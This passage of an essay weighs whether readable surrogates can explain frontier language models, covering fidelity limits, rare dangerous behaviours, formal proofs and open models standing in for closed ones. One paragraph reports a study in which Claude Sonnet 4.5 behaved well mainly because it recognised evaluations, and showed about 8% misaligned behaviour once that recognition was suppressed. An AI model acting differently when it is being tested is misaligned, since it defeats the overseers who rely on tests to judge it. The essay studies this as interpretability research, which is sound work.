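A surrogate that agrees with a frontier model on every input would need the whole list of facts and the model's mistakes, which an encyclopedia can't supply. When two models from different companies both answered one of Bojie Li's obscure questions wrongly, they rarely gave the same wrong answer. Even versions of a model that share weights matched in only about 30% to 55% of such cases. On questions about founding years, 37% to 47% of answers were wrong, so a perfect copy would need many invented years that are specific to one model. The invented years might follow some shorter rule, but that is conjecture.

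These numbers make it very unlikely that a person could read an exact surrogate from beginning to end. Rao draws a much broader conclusion, a "trilemma" for regulators: no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The proof sets a limit on the complexity that a person can take in. A model with unrestricted capabilities can exceed that limit by any amount, so an explanation within the limit must differ from the model somewhere. Rao then says that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, and relies on the bound

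$$e_f(k) \ge \min_{x,\; y \ne f(x)} d(f(x), y),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two outputs.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the right-hand side includes neither the explanation's size, $k$, nor the model's complexity, so the bound can't grow with the gap between them. If the outputs are labels and any two different labels are at distance 1, the bound equals 1, which means only that the explanation is wrong on at least one input. If outputs can be arbitrarily close together, the bound falls to zero.

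The network described earlier follows a simple rule on every image but one. Adding more arbitrary exceptions would make the network more complex, but the rule's fidelity would stay almost perfect as long as the exceptions rarely came up.

Rao also treats a limit on Kolmogorov complexity as a limit on what people can interpret, but a telephone directory is highly complex in this sense and easy to use. The theorems show that no fixed limit on length allows exact agreement with every possible model. They don't show whether a regulator could get a 20-page explanation with 99% fidelity on loan applications. Rao recommends that regulators state, for each purpose, which inputs matter, how much error they tolerate and what kind of explanation they accept, which is sensible whether or not one accepts the trilemma.

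### Agreement in ordinary use

A surrogate for ordinary use can leave out facts that hardly anyone asks about. Suppose the model knows 320 billion facts and the questions follow Zipf's law, so that the tenth most popular fact comes up a tenth as often as the most popular one. The 420,000 most popular facts would then answer half of the questions and fill about 8,500 pages. Answering 90% would take 21 billion facts and 430 million pages. Bojie Li notes that knowledge on the web follows such a pattern, but it is an assumption here that people's questions do too.

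Perhaps the surrogate could keep the facts in a table, so that people would need to read only the procedures for using them, such as how the model interprets a question or combines two facts. Bojie Li's data give this idea some support, since reasoning has needed fewer parameters over time and facts have not. Research on "grokking" gives it a little more. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a network that seems only to have memorized its training examples can suddenly switch to a method that works on new ones, and how its internal complexity typically falls as it switches. Morris and colleagues found that language models memorize until their capacity is full and then begin to generalize.

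None of this shows that the procedures are short enough to read. A newer model that reasons as well as an older one with 70 billion parameters may still have 7 billion. Nor is it clear that anyone could separate the procedures from the facts. Bojie Li divides a model's parameters into shares for facts, procedures and language, but doesn't measure the shares. Attention layers can hold facts too, although researchers often describe the feed-forward layers as the place where a transformer keeps them. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, the models still stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

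Some of what looks like procedure may also be a long list. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) cites an estimate that people know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. At ten bits per line, a megabyte would fill 16,000 pages.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a broadly capable system has any compact description. They point out that three rules are enough to avoid ever losing at noughts and crosses, while instruction books have largely failed to capture how to play Go well. They suggest that any small set of rules for Go leaves out many others that matter. They expect a system that can do many different things to be even harder to compress, because so many facts about the world do not follow from general principles. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

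The point about balloons fits the measurements of stored facts, but the point about Go is weaker. A program that learns Go only by playing against itself receives no outside facts, so its training code and random seed determine all its weights. A few pages of code are therefore a complete description, although nobody can read a strategy from them. Go may have no short readable strategy, but the difficulty of the game doesn't prove that. Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how networks learn, because the code for learning is short. A reader can't tell from that code how a trained model will respond to a particular prompt.

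High average fidelity is harder to achieve on long answers. If a surrogate picks the same next token as its teacher 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 0.7% chance of reproducing a 500-token answer. Nguyen's back-off rule matched its teacher on only 56.7% of tokens in children's stories. Exact agreement is too strict a standard, since different words can mean the same thing, but a looser one requires someone to judge whether two answers are equivalent.

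Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more general case against short explanations in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that an explanation of less than a kilobyte could capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If one could, they argue, the model itself could probably be far smaller. But a kilobyte is an extreme target. A 200-page surrogate would be several hundred times longer, and people read books of that length. Models have also become much smaller for a given level of reasoning, so the possibility that a model could be smaller still is no reason to reject a shorter description of it.

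Their argument about rare cases is more serious. Compression loses unusual cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that risks often arise in these. Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million and its surrogate leaves this out. Testers would need about three million random prompts to have a 95% chance of finding even one disagreement between the two, while a service that answers a billion prompts a day would produce the behaviour about a thousand times daily. Their premise is plausible but still a conjecture, because they don't measure how much dangerous behaviour is this rare. Some of it may be common and follow a simple rule.

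### One task or one hazard

Some researchers have given up on explaining whole models and turned to narrower questions. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims at complete reverse engineering, a change its leader also described in a talk (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress. Methods such as sparse autoencoders leave large errors that don't appear to be going away, and networks can compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models also now act over many steps and use tools. The team sees no sign that models built to be interpretable will become cheap enough to use at the frontier, but it doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could eventually succeed.

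Its main example of a narrower approach is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing them as tests. Anthropic researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without a surrogate and with very little understanding of the rest of the model.

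Leo Gao, whose team built the sparse transformers, still wants to understand networks fully. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding increasingly simple and faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it easier to work out what a network is actually doing. The sparse circuits perform single tasks in small models, so they are better evidence for narrow surrogates than for a surrogate of a whole frontier model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* warns that dismissing the field outright could steer people away from a topic that turns out to be important, which is a good reason to continue the research but doesn't make success more likely.

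Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that a real MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are involved in a task but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. A scan without that detail could still help with a particular hazard.

Narrow surrogates work best when the inputs are already limited. The essay scorers that Hemenway and Wolfe copied, for example, received only answers to a known prompt. Requests involving a hazard have no such limit, because an attacker chooses the words. A short rule might correctly predict that a model refuses plain requests for malware, but fail when the spelling is scrambled. Deciding which texts are requests for malware is a difficult language task, so the surrogate needs either a very long definition or another model that nobody can read.

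Testing does become easier. If a surrogate and its teacher agree on 3,000 random prompts about the hazard, testers can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts. Testing for a rare behaviour in general use takes three million prompts. The result doesn't cover kinds of prompts the testers didn't think of.

### Surrogates that machines read

A surrogate that is too long for people to read may still be useful if a machine can search it. A computer can find any entry in a sorted table of 320 billion facts with at most 39 comparisons. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that AI systems turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. People would have to trust the specification and a much simpler program that checks the proof, but they would not have to read the code or find the proof themselves.

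Solvers have proved properties of small surrogates, such as VIPER's tree for simplified Pong, but those proofs don't apply to the teacher. Engineers can run the surrogate in the teacher's place, in which case it has to perform well but needn't be faithful. Otherwise, they have to prove that the surrogate and teacher agree, which is NP-hard even for tree ensembles. They also have to write the property they want to prove as a formula, which is easy for "the paddle never misses the ball" but not for "the model never helps anyone build a weapon". Whether the proposal would work for a frontier model is therefore still conjecture.

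Language models could also read a long surrogate and answer questions about it. Lillicrap and Kording concede that future AI might understand networks that people never could, and Google DeepMind reports that AI agents can already carry out some investigations of models. How far people can rely on a model's answer depends on how easily they can check it. If the model reports an input on which the surrogate and the teacher disagree, anyone can run both and check. A report that no dangerous input exists is harder to check, because people have to repeat the search, demand a proof or trust a model that they can't read.

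### Open models in place of closed ones

*Surrogate Fidelity* measured how well open models can stand in for closed ones, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The surrogate is another language model, which is no shorter than its target but can be inspected.

The main test used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, each with a passage and a yes-or-no question. For each model, the researchers calculated

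$$\ell = \ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model favours "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in $\ell$, called the attribution of that sentence. Suppose two models both start with $\ell = 2$, and deleting the first sentence lowers it to 0 in one model but has no effect in the other. They make the same prediction but rely on different evidence.

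The researchers measured agreement by $r^2$, the share of the variation in one model's values that a linear formula can predict from the other's. The median across all model pairs was 0.72 for predictions and 0.45 for attributions. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on attributions fell to 0.17. Noise explains little of the gap, because repeated measurements of attributions agreed with an $r^2$ of at least 0.91. Across all datasets, predictions agreed more than attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons.

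The two models' predictions agree partly because both are often right. Among questions with the answer "yes" that both models answered correctly, the order was reversed, and attributions agreed more closely ($r^2$ of 0.56) than predictions did ($r^2$ of 0.21). Agreement in predictions is therefore a poor guide to whether two models rely on the same evidence.

Looking inside the open model did not solve the problem. The open models' average attention patterns were very similar (median $r^2$ of 0.90), but they predicted almost none of the variation in any model's attributions ($r^2$ of 0.002). An auditor who found the same attention pattern in several open models would therefore learn very little about which sentences a closed model's output depends on.

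The substitution works better for some prompts than others. The study used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, it was right 47% of the time. The study left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities, so it has no results for several models that outsiders most want to understand.

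A readable surrogate of the open model would add its own errors. If it agreed with the open model on 95% of inputs, and the open model agreed with the closed one on 90%, the surrogate could disagree with the closed model on up to 15%.
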